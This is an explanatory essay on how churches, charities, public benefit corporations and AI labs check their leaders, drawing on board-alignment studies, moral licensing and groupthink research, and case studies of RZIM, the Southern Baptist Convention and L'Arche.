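# How ideologically motivated organizations audit their own leaders

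## What does it take to check a leader?

An ideologically motivated organization chooses its members, directors and funders partly because they share a belief about what is right or urgent. Examples include churches, famine charities, political parties, companies with a social mission, and AI labs whose founders set out to make AI safe. These organizations, like any other, need checks on their leaders. A check is any arrangement that lets someone other than the leader find out what the leader did, judge it and act on it. Boards of directors, outside auditors, complaints lines and members' votes are all checks.

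The definition depends on how an organization picks its people, not on whether its beliefs are true. The staff of a malaria charity are right that malaria kills children, but their treasurer may still be too fond of the founder to check his receipts. The category is imprecise, since most employers like applicants who care about the work. A check on the leader depends on how many of the people who oversee the leader got their positions by agreeing with the leader.

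Two of the best-known AI developers fit the definition. A group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit humanity. It later built a large business, which makes ChatGPT, under the nonprofit's control. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors.

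### Boards and owners

A board of directors is a small group with final authority over an organization. It hires the chief executive, can fire them, and approves the largest decisions. Directors who come from outside usually have other jobs, so most of what they know about the organization comes from the managers they oversee. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, part of the state law that governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's own officers is "fully protected". Few people would serve without this protection, but it means a chief executive can mislead a board without any director having failed in a duty.

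Shareholders have power over a company's board because whoever holds most of the voting shares can generally remove any director, with or without a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need a reason to remove one, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. If the charter lets one class of stock elect a particular director, only the holders of that class can remove that director without a reason. A founder can use these exceptions to protect some directors from removal by ordinary investors.

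Shareholders have a motive to use their power, because they keep whatever money remains after the company has paid everyone else, and they lose when managers waste it. Economists call them residual claimants. The managers usually bear only a small part of the loss. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) examines this problem by dividing every decision into four steps. Suppose a chief executive proposes to buy a building (initiation). The board approves the purchase (ratification), the chief executive buys it (implementation), and the board later reviews the result and sets the chief executive's pay accordingly (monitoring). Fama and Jensen called the first and third steps decision management, and the second and fourth decision control. They claim that wherever managers don't bear most of the financial loss from their own mistakes, the organizations that survive don't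 let any one person both manage and control the same decision.

The board sits at the top of this arrangement, and in a listed company it has outside help. A fall in the share price is a public signal that something has gone wrong, and an outsider can replace the board by buying up the shares or winning over the shareholders. Because of this last resort, Fama and Jensen thought it natural for managers to sit on the board and even to nominate its outside members. Managers know things that outsiders don't, especially about each other. To learn those things, a board has to protect the managers who share them, so Fama and Jensen expected that in practice only the board could fire a top manager who sat on it.

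One argument is that if a form of organization lasts, it must be checking its leaders well enough to survive. This explains why boards exist, but it doesn't measure how often they catch anything.

### Organizations without owners

A charity or a church may not pay out profits, so nobody owns a claim on any surplus. Fama and Jensen explained that donors would hardly give if shareholders could pocket the gifts. But without owners, nobody can buy the organization and replace its leaders, and usually nobody can vote them out. Most of these boards are self-appointing, meaning that the directors choose their own successors without a vote by owners or the organization's members.

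Scholars disagree about how much of a problem self-appointing boards are. Fama and Jensen saw them as part of the solution. They observed that nonprofit boards have few or no insiders as voting members and consist largely of unpaid people who give substantial money or time, and that their continued giving reassures other donors that the board takes its job seriously. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, concluded instead that nonprofit managers have an autonomy with almost no parallel elsewhere in the economy. Arom (2020), in *Members as Monitors*, pointed out that nonprofit directors normally answer to nobody. By contrast, when Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sold shares without votes in 2017, investors complained and major stock indexes dropped the company.

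Arom considers who else could, in principle, do the shareholders' job. Donors can stop giving but have no formal authority over how a charity spends what they already gave. The people a charity serves often know a good deal about it but can rarely sue. State officials can sue, and in California, for example, the Attorney General has primary responsibility for supervising charities and protecting their assets. But a survey that Arom cites found that 31 percent of US states and territories had at most one full-time employee enforcing charity law, and only 19 percent had ten or more. Every state's law also lets nonprofits have voting members with powers much like shareholders', and many congregations elect their boards, but most charities have no such members. Arom also cites a survey of more than 5,000 American nonprofits in which only 32 percent of boards were very active in monitoring the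 organization's performance.

Yet most charities seem to work. Glaeser thought their governance was weak, but he also wrote that large-scale looting of endowments was almost unheard of, which he credited to competition for customers and donors. He gave no count to support this impression, and looting is only the crudest form of misconduct. A director can bully staff or risk strangers' safety without taking anything from the endowment. Glaeser also expected competition to constrain nonprofits less as they grew rich, because they could stop courting donors and follow the tastes of their own senior staff. He traced this pattern in universities, hospitals and, to a lesser degree, art museums.

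Keeping insiders off the board makes collusion harder, but it also cuts the board off from the people who know what is going on. Universities work around this, as Fama and Jensen described, by giving trustees reports from faculty senates and outside reviewers. They also appoint presidents and deans for fixed terms, so that they are evaluated when their terms end, whether or not anyone has complained.

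The Roman Catholic Church was the only donor-funded nonprofit Fama and Jensen knew of that had no board of major donors with real control. Its parish councils only advise, and Fama and Jensen saw little that limited the Pope's discretion. They argued that priests' commitment, secured by vows and training, takes the place of a board. A celibate priest has no family to enrich, and one whose skills are useful only to the Church has good reason to want it to survive. But this argument covers only the theft of donations, and a vow of obedience can't make it easier for a priest to report his bishop.

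### Companies with a public purpose

A Delaware public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public purpose written in its charter. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may look after workers, neighbours or the public only so far as this also benefits the shareholders financially. Delaware created the form in 2013. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) recounts that the state made it easier to adopt in 2020. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to soon.

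The public benefit corporation form permits directors to pursue a public purpose, but it is much weaker as a check on them. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help, so those people can't sue over it. Only shareholders can, and only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, shareholders would need a $2 billion stake to sue. The company must report on its purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, and it needs no outside verification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

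*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first court ruling on these directors' duties, issued on July 29, 2026. A privately held public benefit corporation needed money. Two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on the board, lent it the money as debt that they could convert into shares, which would raise their holding from about 25 percent of the company to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued the independent committee that had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary company, directors selling control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance all three interests, and that the law protects their decision if it was informed, disinterested and not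 so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

Those shareholders were complaining mainly about money. No Delaware court had yet ruled on whether directors had neglected a public purpose, and the ruling suggests that such a case would be hard to win. Ordinary shareholders still elect the board, unless the charter lets someone else fill some of the seats, as Anthropic's does.

### Speaking up or leaving

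Boards and courts act late, and usually because someone lower down has objected. In the standard account, by the economist Albert Hirschman, a member, employee or customer who dislikes what an organization is doing can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice").

Exit can be a strong check by itself. An investor who cashes in her mutual fund shares takes money away from the manager without having to persuade anyone else, and Fama and Jensen thought this was why the boards of these funds matter less than other boards. A donor's exit is weaker, since it stops only future gifts. An employee's exit may hurt the leader badly, or it may rid the leader of someone troublesome.

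Loyalty affects both exit and voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman treated exit as almost effortless for everyone but the loyal, and voice as taking time, effort and sometimes money. Loyalty keeps some people in who would otherwise leave, and some of them will speak up. But a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave, and a leader who is sure that nobody will leave can ignore it. Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice, because some people find speaking up rewarding in itself, as when they enjoy a protest march.

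Believers have more at stake, whether they resign or complain about the leader. Resigning can mean giving up the cause and most of their friends as well as their salary. Complaining can feel like a duty to the cause or a betrayal of it, and the theory doesn't predict which feeling will be stronger.

### Four conditions

A check on a leader works only if the information arrives, someone independent judges it, that person has the power to act, and the decision survives the reaction. Because all four steps are necessary, a moderate weakness at each one makes the whole check much weaker. If each step works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole check works about 41 percent of the time.

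The law professor David Schizer has a similar test, which Arom uses, for whether a monitor has the incentive, influence and information to do the job. The test does not separately cover what happens after the monitor acts.

At a hypothetical charity that digs wells, the bookkeeper, Ruth, notices that the executive director has charged $9,000 of family flights to the charity's card.

She tells her manager, who is the director's deputy. He says that the director will surely pay it back and that a scandal would leave several villages without water, so she drops it. Or she writes it up anyway, but the report that reaches the board lists travel as a single line of $61,000, which the board members accept in good faith without learning what she found.

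Suppose the receipts do reach the treasurer. She helped to found the charity and has watched the director sleep in airports for it. She is honest, but she sees the flights as an overdue holiday for a tired man and his children. She asks two other trustees, who joined the board through the same circle of friends, and they agree with her, but none of the three is independent.

An outside accountant has no such history. He concludes that the flights were for private purposes and writes to the board to say so, which is all he can do. The trustees file the letter away, the members have no vote to remove them, and the state's only charity investigator has a long queue of cases.

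In another version of the case, a majority of the board reads the letter and dismisses the director. By the next morning, the three largest donors, all of whom came to the charity through him, have frozen their gifts, and half of the field staff have signed a demand for his return. He is back within two weeks, much as Sam Altman returned to OpenAI within days of being removed by its board in November 2023. The trustees who voted against the director resign, and the charity lets Ruth's contract lapse.

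The board should reverse its decision if the flights turn out to have been a booking error, and angry donors may be the ones who point this out. The fourth condition fails when the board reinstates the director only because of pressure, without checking the receipts again.

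## Does shared belief weaken the checks on leaders?

The treasurer of the well-digging charity excused the director's flights because she had known him for years. It's less clear whether three strangers would have excused them if all they shared with him was a belief that villages need clean water. Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways a shared belief could weaken checks on leaders. Directors may judge a like-minded leader too kindly, staff may break rules for the cause or keep quiet out of loyalty, and a whole group may overlook the same danger. But there is also a serious argument that believers make the best critics.

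### Boards that share the chief executive's politics

Researchers can rarely measure what directors believe. The main exception is the politics of people who run American listed companies, because US law makes their larger campaign donations public. *Birds of a feather* (Lee, Lee and Nagarajan, 2014) covers 2,695 US corporations between 1996 and 2009. It compares each chief executive's politics with those of the company's independent directors, who sit on the board but don't work for the company.

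The measure needs only two numbers per person: R, the amount given to Republicans over an election cycle, and D, the amount given to Democrats. The person's score is (R − D) / (R + D), which runs from −1 for someone who gave only to Democrats to +1 for someone who gave only to Republicans. The alignment between a chief executive and a board is then:

1 − |chief executive's score − directors' average score| / 2

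A chief executive with a score of +1 whose directors average +0.2 has an alignment of 0.6.

Lee and colleagues found that companies with higher alignment had lower valuations and operating profits. Their boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed poorly, and they tied pay less closely to results. These companies were also more likely to commit accounting fraud. The Conference Board's *When the Board Agrees with the CEO's Politics, Oversight Suffers* (2014) reports that a small increase in alignment went with a 3 percent increase in the marginal probability of high-profile fraud, and that the effects were strongest on small boards that met the chief executive often. Few companies commit fraud on that scale, so a 3 percent increase may not amount to many cases. But researchers can count only detected frauds, and a board that monitors less will detect fewer.

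Lee and colleagues checked that other kinds of similarity on the board did not explain their results, and gave evidence that the donations reflected real beliefs rather than attempts to buy political favour. In *CEO-Board Political Alignment and Firm Performance*, Grabowski, Robichaud and Wangrow (2025) also found that companies performed worse when the chief executive and board were politically aligned, though less so when the chief executive felt strongly in control of events.

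Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity Breeds Trust*, repeated the main tests on newer data, with 26,228 yearly observations of companies up to 2019, and got the same results for dismissals and company value across the whole sample. They then split the companies by how much power outside shareholders had over managers, measured by the share of stock that large institutions held and an index of rules that protect managers from shareholders. The harm appeared only where outside shareholders were weak, and aligned boards at the other companies were as ready as other boards to dismiss a failing chief executive.

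This split is the most useful result for judging ideologically motivated organizations, because many of them have no shareholders. A charity with a self-appointing board resembles the companies where alignment did harm, but only loosely, since a large donor or a regulator might provide some of the oversight that a strong shareholder would. Party politics is also a poor proxy for a founding belief, because two directors of a malaria charity may vote for different parties yet share the same excessive faith in bed nets.

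### Telling friends the bad news

A like-minded board may hear more from the leader than a suspicious one. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, a company must choose one project out of many:

1. Shareholders elect a board, with a level of independence between 0 and 1.
2. The chief executive learns something about the projects and, if the board doesn't already know it, decides whether to tell.
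3. The board gathers information of its own and decides how hard to monitor. Its effort gives it a probability π of taking over the decision and imposing the project it prefers.
4. With the remaining probability, 1 − π, the chief executive chooses the project after hearing the board's advice.

In this model, a chief executive who tells the board what he knows gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. More independent boards monitor harder, so above a certain level of independence he keeps quiet. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier board, which monitors less but knows more. In terms of the four conditions of a working check, they accept a less independent judge so that the judge gets the information.

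The argument depends on the chief executive being the board's main source of information. If Ruth, the charity's bookkeeper, can write directly to the trustees, they rely less on the director's goodwill. Adams and Ferreira also considered separating the jobs of advising and monitoring the leader, as some European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. The leader can then confide in advisers without giving the monitors information that would help them overrule him.

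Dasgupta and colleagues couldn't observe what chief executives told their boards, so they looked for signs of this extra candour in what directors and companies did afterwards. Independent directors usually profit less than chief executives when they trade their own company's shares, presumably because they know less. For large share purchases, this gap was narrower at politically aligned companies, although the difference was statistically significant over only two of the four periods tested. Aligned companies were also more likely to sell off bad acquisitions and to admit in their accounts that assets had lost value. Their share prices were less prone to sudden crashes, which can happen when managers hide bad news until they no longer can. This last effect was tiny. When alignment rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, the two measures of crash risk fell by only 2.3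 and 2.5 percent of a standard deviation.

To show that alignment caused the difference, Dasgupta and colleagues used the expansion of Sinclair, a conservative television company that buys local stations across the United States. When Sinclair arrived in an area, the directors who lived there shifted towards the Republicans, while chief executives did not noticeably shift. This changed how closely boards matched their chief executives for reasons that had little to do with how well anyone ran the company. The design is clever, but directors' scores moved by only 0.023 on a scale two points wide. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the shift as 74 percent of the average score, but that percentage is large only because the average was close to zero.

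The researchers expected chief executives to benefit from candour only where outsiders could punish them for a later disaster, since executives who are safe either way have no reason to confess early. The results roughly fit this expectation. Among companies with many institutional shareholders, the t-statistics for the link between alignment and fewer crashes were −2.3 and −2.8, beyond the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. Among the other companies they were −1.4 and −1.2, which are weaker results but not clearly different from those of the first group.

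All these signs concern bad business news, such as a failing acquisition. A leader can expect sympathy for an honest mistake, and so may well report it to a friendly board. The director who charged his family's flights to the charity has much less reason to come forward. If alignment also made leaders candid about misconduct, Lee and colleagues should not have found more fraud at aligned companies.

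### What correlations can't show

Apart from the Sinclair test, these are correlations, so they can't show that adding a sceptic to a board would improve it. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach argued that many such studies don't separate how directors came to be on the board from what they did once there.

A founder too dominant to be removed could fill the board with people who agree with him and keep his job through years of poor results. A comparison of companies would then show that like-minded boards rarely dismiss their leaders, even though the founder's power caused both the agreement and the lack of dismissals. Some evidence suggests that boards form this way. *External Networking* found that powerful chief executives add more directors from their own networks, though it also noted innocent reasons for doing so, such as a cheaper search for candidates.

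Directors also sort themselves by politics. *Incoming CEO's political views may drive director departure in a firm* (2023) describes a study by John Busenbark, Jonathan Bundy and M. K. Chin of 203 listed companies that changed chief executive between 2008 and 2012. Directors tended to leave when the new chief executive's politics opposed theirs, but less often if they already knew the newcomer well. Political agreement can also develop after people join a company. *Selection or socialization* (2025) found that strongly partisan chief executives had more politically uniform management teams, but found only weak evidence that they had hired people for their politics.

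Ideologically motivated organizations deliberately select people who share their beliefs, so outsiders should treat that selection as part of the risk. A donor can reasonably see a like-minded board as a warning sign without knowing whether the like-mindedness causes weak oversight or results from it. But if the underlying problem is a founder whom nobody can remove, replacing two believers with two sceptics won't fix it, because the founder can arrange for the sceptics to leave.

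### Wrongdoing for a good cause

Other researchers have asked whether believing they are good makes people behave worse. Moral licensing is the idea that a good deed leaves people feeling entitled to a bad one. In the original 2001 demonstration, participants who had picked a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another.

Moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing good, would explain many charity scandals, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared. In 2015 Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies and estimated a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Journals prefer to publish experiments that find an effect, however, which can inflate such averages. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, one method reduced the estimate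 to 0.18 and another to −0.05, which is close to zero.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) later ran a much harsher test, reported in *Moral Licensing*. They drew studies at random from the published literature and repeated them online, with two and a half times as many participants and methods fixed in advance. Licensing had appeared in 73 percent of the original findings, but it appeared in only two of the 25 findings in the repeats, one of them marginal. Five showed the opposite, with good deeds leading to more good deeds, and 18 showed neither. The original experiments had been far too small to reliably detect an effect of the size found in the repeats; the typical one had about an 11 percent chance of doing so.

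*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which participants were watched with those in which they weren't. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when people were watched and zero when they weren't. People who take part online usually aren't watched, which might explain why Donnelly and colleagues found so little. Rotella and colleagues suggest that the licence comes from reputation, since observers judge a person less harshly once they think well of him. If so, licensing matters to checks on leaders mainly because it affects the people doing the checking. But the experiments weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and they may have differed in other ways.

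Experiments with real workers conflict too. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports an experiment with more than 1,500 hired workers, in which 24 percent more of them shirked when the employer did good works. A similar experiment by other researchers tested misreporting and found that the employer's good works made workers more honest, by about as much as signing an honour code did. Moral licensing is therefore a poor basis for suspecting any particular leader.

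Research inside charities has produced more detailed accounts but no comparison group. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* describes interviews with 34 staff and volunteers at nongovernmental organizations, who recounted 151 cases of unethical conduct. The researchers linked 92 percent of the cases to what they call the NGO halo, the belief that the organization is good. They described three ways it can lead to misconduct: people think the cause justifies the act, they think themselves morally superior, or they are too naive to suspect colleagues. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, who works on the halo theory, warns that people who assume their colleagues will always act ethically can underestimate the need for oversight. The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret because the researchers were looking for the halo and didn't ask staff at a bank or a supermarket the same questions.

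Ruth's manager, who told her that a scandal would leave villages without water, was protecting the charity rather than himself. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, studied this kind of conduct by asking employees whether they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organization look good. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with their organization were more willing to do such things, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The questions measured what people said they would do. Many people who would admit on a questionnaire that they would tell a small lie would never falsify a safety test, while others would falsify the test but not admit to the lie.

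### Loyalty and silence

Checks also depend on people like Ruth speaking up. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, argued that reporting a colleague is fair to the people the colleague harmed but can seem disloyal to the group. In one of their studies, people who valued fairness more relative to loyalty said they were more willing to report wrongdoing. Because this was only a correlation, in other studies Waytz and colleagues asked some participants to write about the importance of fairness and others about the importance of loyalty. Those who wrote about fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing, and in the last study they were also more likely to actually report a fellow worker in an online marketplace.

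The result is worrying for any organization that praises loyalty every week. But the stakes were very low, because the online workers didn't know the person they reported, had no career to lose and didn't share a cause. A short writing exercise also can't show whether employees are loyal to the director, which may lead them to protect him, or to the villages, which may lead them to report him.

Groupthink is the best-known theory of how close-knit groups make bad decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis set it out in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), after studying American foreign-policy disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He concluded that close-knit advisers had come to value agreement more than assessing the plan realistically. They kept their doubts to themselves, took silence for consent and shielded the leader from unwelcome information. Janis thought closeness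 was most dangerous when combined with other conditions, such as isolation from outside experts, a leader who made his preference known early, and stress.

Groupthink is a popular idea, but it has held up much less well as a tested theory. Janis picked his cases knowing how they had ended. Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, had raters score historical accounts of political decisions on a standard set of descriptions. Faulty procedures and structures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but the closeness of the group, which was central to the theory, did not. Mullen, Anthony and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making*, pooled experiments and found that closeness tended to worsen decisions when it came from members liking each other and to improve them when it came from commitment to the task.

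If this holds outside the laboratory, a donor should worry more about a board of old friends than about a board of strangers who all care about malaria, though many founding boards are made up of old friends who share a cause.

### Why believers may object more

Someone who doesn't care about an organization has little reason to fight for it. The psychologist Dominic Packer built his normative conflict model on this point in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). A norm is whatever the group treats as proper behavior, and a normative conflict arises when a member thinks a norm falls short of some other standard, such as the group's purpose.

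Packer predicted that weakly and strongly attached members would behave differently. When weakly attached members see a conflict, they drift away or stop taking part, because the group isn't worth the trouble. Strongly attached members usually conform, and do so sincerely, as long as they see nothing wrong, so an outsider may mistake them for blind followers. But when they think the group is harming itself, they are the most likely to object, because they want it to do better and will put up with some hostility to improve it.

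*Avoiding Groupthink* (Packer, 2009), a study of students, found that those who identified weakly with their group tended to keep quiet about problems that affected the whole group, while those who identified strongly were willing to speak. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) found that strongly identified members became more willing to dissent when led to consider how a norm harmed the group rather than individuals.

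This challenges the view that an organization should add neutral outsiders to offset its believers. An indifferent trustee might have spotted the family flights and resigned, while one who cared about the wells might have stayed to argue about every receipt. That trustee would also have known enough about the work to tell a real expense from a false one. This is also consistent with Hirschman's account of loyalty.

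A student in a study, though, can criticize a norm more easily than an employee can accuse the founder who hired her. In Packer's model, strongly attached members may go along uneasily if they expect dissent to do too much harm to themselves or the group. Members of a charity have a ready reason to do so during an emergency appeal. Organizations can try to reduce the expected harm through practices such as appointing a devil's advocate. Leaders can also define loyalty to the cause as loyalty to themselves, so that a member who objects to them appears to be attacking the cause.

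Packer and the theorists of loyalty disagree less than they seem to. Both predict that a committed member who sees no harm to the group's purpose will stay quiet, but they differ over what she will do once she sees harm. Whether shared belief weakens the checks on leaders therefore depends largely on whether it keeps members from seeing the harm.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

Suppose an AI lab asks three reviewers to check a model for safety problems before releasing it, and each reviewer misses 30 percent of the problems. If they err independently, the chance that all three miss a given problem is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

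Now suppose that all three believe the lab must release quickly to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that this belief makes them all miss the same 20 percent of problems. Each reviewer independently misses 12.5 percent of the rest. Each one still misses 30 percent overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all three miss a problem is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 percent.

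This is a correlated failure: several reviewers miss the same problem for the same reason, so adding more of them helps little.

| Number of reviewers | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Nobody in this example is dishonest, lazy or afraid. To detect the trouble, the lab would have to check whether the reviewers miss the same problems, and for that it needs somebody who can find the problems they all missed. Grading the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the trouble, since each has the same 30 percent miss rate in both cases.

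The 20 percent is an invented figure, and a real blind spot could be much smaller or larger, but the example illustrates how little extra believers add. With three reviewers already, two more who share the belief reduce the failure rate from 20.2 percent to 20.0 percent. One outsider who also misses 30 percent of problems, but independently of the others, reduces it to about 6 percent. Even an outsider who misses 60 percent would reduce it to about 12 percent, if the lab acts on what the outsider finds.

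## How did religious organizations fail to check their leaders?

Some failures by religious organizations to check their leaders are unusually well documented because, after sexual misconduct scandals, several organizations opened their emails and archives to investigators and published the results. Readers can follow a complaint through these reports and see where it stopped. They can't tell from the reports how often religious checks fail, since organizations don't commission inquiries when a check quickly catches the problem.

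### A ministry that vouched for its founder

Ravi Zacharias was a preacher who toured the world defending Christianity with philosophical arguments. His organization, Ravi Zacharias International Ministries (RZIM), was the largest of its kind. In 2017 a Canadian woman, Lori Anne Thompson, accused him of manipulating her into sending him sexual images. He said she had sent them unasked, and he sued her and her husband, alleging extortion. The two sides settled that November and signed a nondisclosure agreement.

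Ravi Zacharias's board knew about the accusation against him. Daily Citizen's *Ravi Zacharias Ministry Confirms Founder's Inappropriate Sexual Conduct* quotes his statement that he had failed to guard against "even the appearance of impropriety" and had acknowledged this to the board. Yet the ministry never investigated, according to *Evangelist Ravi Zacharias engaged in sexual misconduct, report says* (2021), although the dispute made international news. Zacharias continued to deny any inappropriate behavior, and the agreement kept the person best placed to contradict him from speaking.

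Ravi Zacharias died in May 2020. That September, Christianity Today reported allegations of abuse by three women who had worked at his spas. The Banner's *Investigation Concludes Ravi Zacharias Was Guilty of Sexual Misconduct* (2021) recounts that his ministry first called the allegations false and said they did not "in any way comport with the man we knew for decades." The ministry vouched for his character before anyone had looked into the facts.

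The board then hired Miller & Martin, an Atlanta law firm, which reported in February 2021. Its investigators found a pattern of sexual misconduct, discovered more than 200 photographs of younger women on Zacharias's mobile devices, and concluded that he had lied in 2017. They found no evidence that anyone on the board or staff had known of the misconduct. But several employees were punished after asking why he travelled with a masseuse or spent weeks alone in Asia.

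Some of the information reached the ministry, but nobody independent assessed it. The directors had the authority to investigate Zacharias in 2017 and didn't use it. By the time of the spa allegations, his eldest daughter was chief executive. The board may have failed to act because it trusted a holy man, or because the ministry carried his name and would struggle to raise money without him.

In 2021 the board admitted that staff, donors and the public had relied on it to hold Zacharias accountable, and that "in this we have failed". It also hired the consulting firm Guidepost Solutions to examine the ministry's structure and culture. Christianity Today reported that the firm interviewed more than 55 people and delivered a near-final draft with 22 recommendations in July 2021. The board published the report seven months later, less than an hour before a magazine story revealed its contents,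 according to Religion News Service. An unsigned letter from the board blamed Zacharias. The directors were still anonymous, so donors who wanted them to resign could not identify them.

### The list that Southern Baptist trustees never saw

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Each church chooses its own pastor and runs its own affairs. Once a year the churches send representatives, called messengers, to a meeting that elects the convention's officers and trustees. Between these annual meetings, an Executive Committee manages the convention's business. The committee has 86 trustees, who meet three times a year, and a staff of about 30.

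For almost two decades, people abused by ministers wrote to the Southern Baptist Convention's Executive Committee, phoned it and appeared at its meetings. Guidepost Solutions' *Report of the Independent Investigation* (2022), based on about 330 interviews and the committee's own files, found that a few senior staff members and the committee's outside lawyers controlled the response and didn't pass the complaints on to the trustees. From 2007, a staff member also kept a list of accused ministers. The latest version had 703 names, and the staff believed 409 of them had belonged to Southern Baptist churches at some point.

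Guidepost found no sign that anyone had used the list to make sure these ministers were out of the pulpit. When it checked the names, nine people still appeared to be in ministry or connected to it, two of them at Southern Baptist churches. The number is probably low because staff had relied heavily on news of arrests, which would have ended many careers anyway. It also leaves out any others who found new churches but had left ministry before the check.

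Many of the 175 current and former trustees who spoke to Guidepost had not known that survivors were contacting the committee, because nobody had told them.

When survivors asked for action, leaders of the Southern Baptist Convention usually answered that it had no authority over its churches. Baptists have held this belief for centuries. But in 2007, after a proposal for a database of accused ministers, lawyers for the convention's Executive Committee explained in a memo how to build one without violating church autonomy. The committee rejected the database in 2008, citing church autonomy. The convention has also expelled churches over doctrine, including Saddleback, one of its largest, in 2023 for having a woman as a pastor. It could have used the same power against churches that knowingly employed abusers, though expelling a church isn't the same as governing it.

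The lawyers' other advice is easier to interpret because it has nothing to do with Baptist teaching. One of them recommended that staff not ask for more details about reports of abuse, since the committee might then have a legal duty to act on them. Guidepost concluded that the leaders' main concern was avoiding liability.

Some of them also seem to have believed they were protecting something sacred. Augie Boto, the committee's general counsel, described the focus on abuse in an internal email as a "satanic scheme to completely distract us from evangelism". He was writing to colleagues, so he had little reason to pretend. If the organization's work saves souls, a scandal that interrupts it means fewer souls are saved. Ruth's manager reasoned the same way about the wells. Steve Gaines, a former convention president, admitted that as a pastor he had delayed reporting a colleague's past abuse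 of a child out of "heartfelt concern and compassion" for the colleague.

A vote finally broke the pattern. In 2021 the committee's president announced a limited outside review, which the committee itself would supervise. Some messengers objected that the committee would be investigating itself. More than 15,000 messengers attended that June's meeting, and they voted overwhelmingly for a separate task force to direct the inquiry. The committee argued for weeks over whether to let investigators see its lawyers' correspondence, then voted in October to allow it. *Top Southern Baptists stonewalled sex abuse victims* (2022) reports that several of the committee's top leaders resigned. Few charities have voting members who could do this. Even here, reaching that vote took a series of newspaper investigations and 14 years from the start of the list.

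The messengers have had less success with reform. They can force a decision in an afternoon, but the staff decide how fast to carry it out after the messengers go home. The committee published the list in May 2022, and in June the messengers approved a public database called Ministry Check and a task force to build it. The task force produced training materials for churches, but when it disbanded in 2024 the database still contained no names. The committee then set up a permanent department for abuse prevention, whose leaders said in early 2025 that the database was not their present focus.

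### A condemnation that L'Arche members never heard about

L'Arche is an international network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. Jean Vanier founded it in France in 1964, and many Catholics regarded him as a living saint. After he died in 2019, L'Arche asked a commission of scholars to investigate him. The commission's report, *Control and Abuse* (Michel, Mourges and colleagues, 2023), identified 25 women with whom he had sexual acts or intimate gestures between 1952 and 2019, often while acting as their spiritual guide. None of the women had a disability. Most of those who came forward described abuse, while some described a consensual relationship.

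Vanier had learned these practices from the circle of his mentor, Thomas Philippe, a Dominican priest who told women that sexual contact with him was a grace from the Virgin Mary. The Church's check on Philippe worked at first. Two women complained in 1951, and the following year the Holy Office, the Vatican department that policed doctrine and serious offenses by priests, opened a case. In May 1956 it found Philippe guilty, banned him from all ministry and closed the community he had founded, which Vanier was by then running.

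But Philippe's supporters undermined the decision. Dominican officials had told some of them about the charges, hoping to silence them. Several, including Vanier's parents and the community's board, knew enough of the facts but dismissed the charges as slander because they were sure that Philippe was holy. Vanier told people that the Church had punished Philippe over doctrine, and few could correct him because the Holy Office kept its findings secret. The Association of Catholics in Ireland's *Vatican Secrecy Facilitated Career of Abuse by 'Living Saint'* (2023) recounts how this secrecy helped the group re-form.

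Philippe's followers kept meeting him in secret. In one letter he asked Vanier for a mechanic's overalls, big enough to wear over his robe. Michel and colleagues concluded that the group founded L'Arche mainly to reunite its members. Vanier wrote to his parents about the plan and added, "not a word to the Holy Office". Philippe was a revered priest at L'Arche for 28 years and abused people there.

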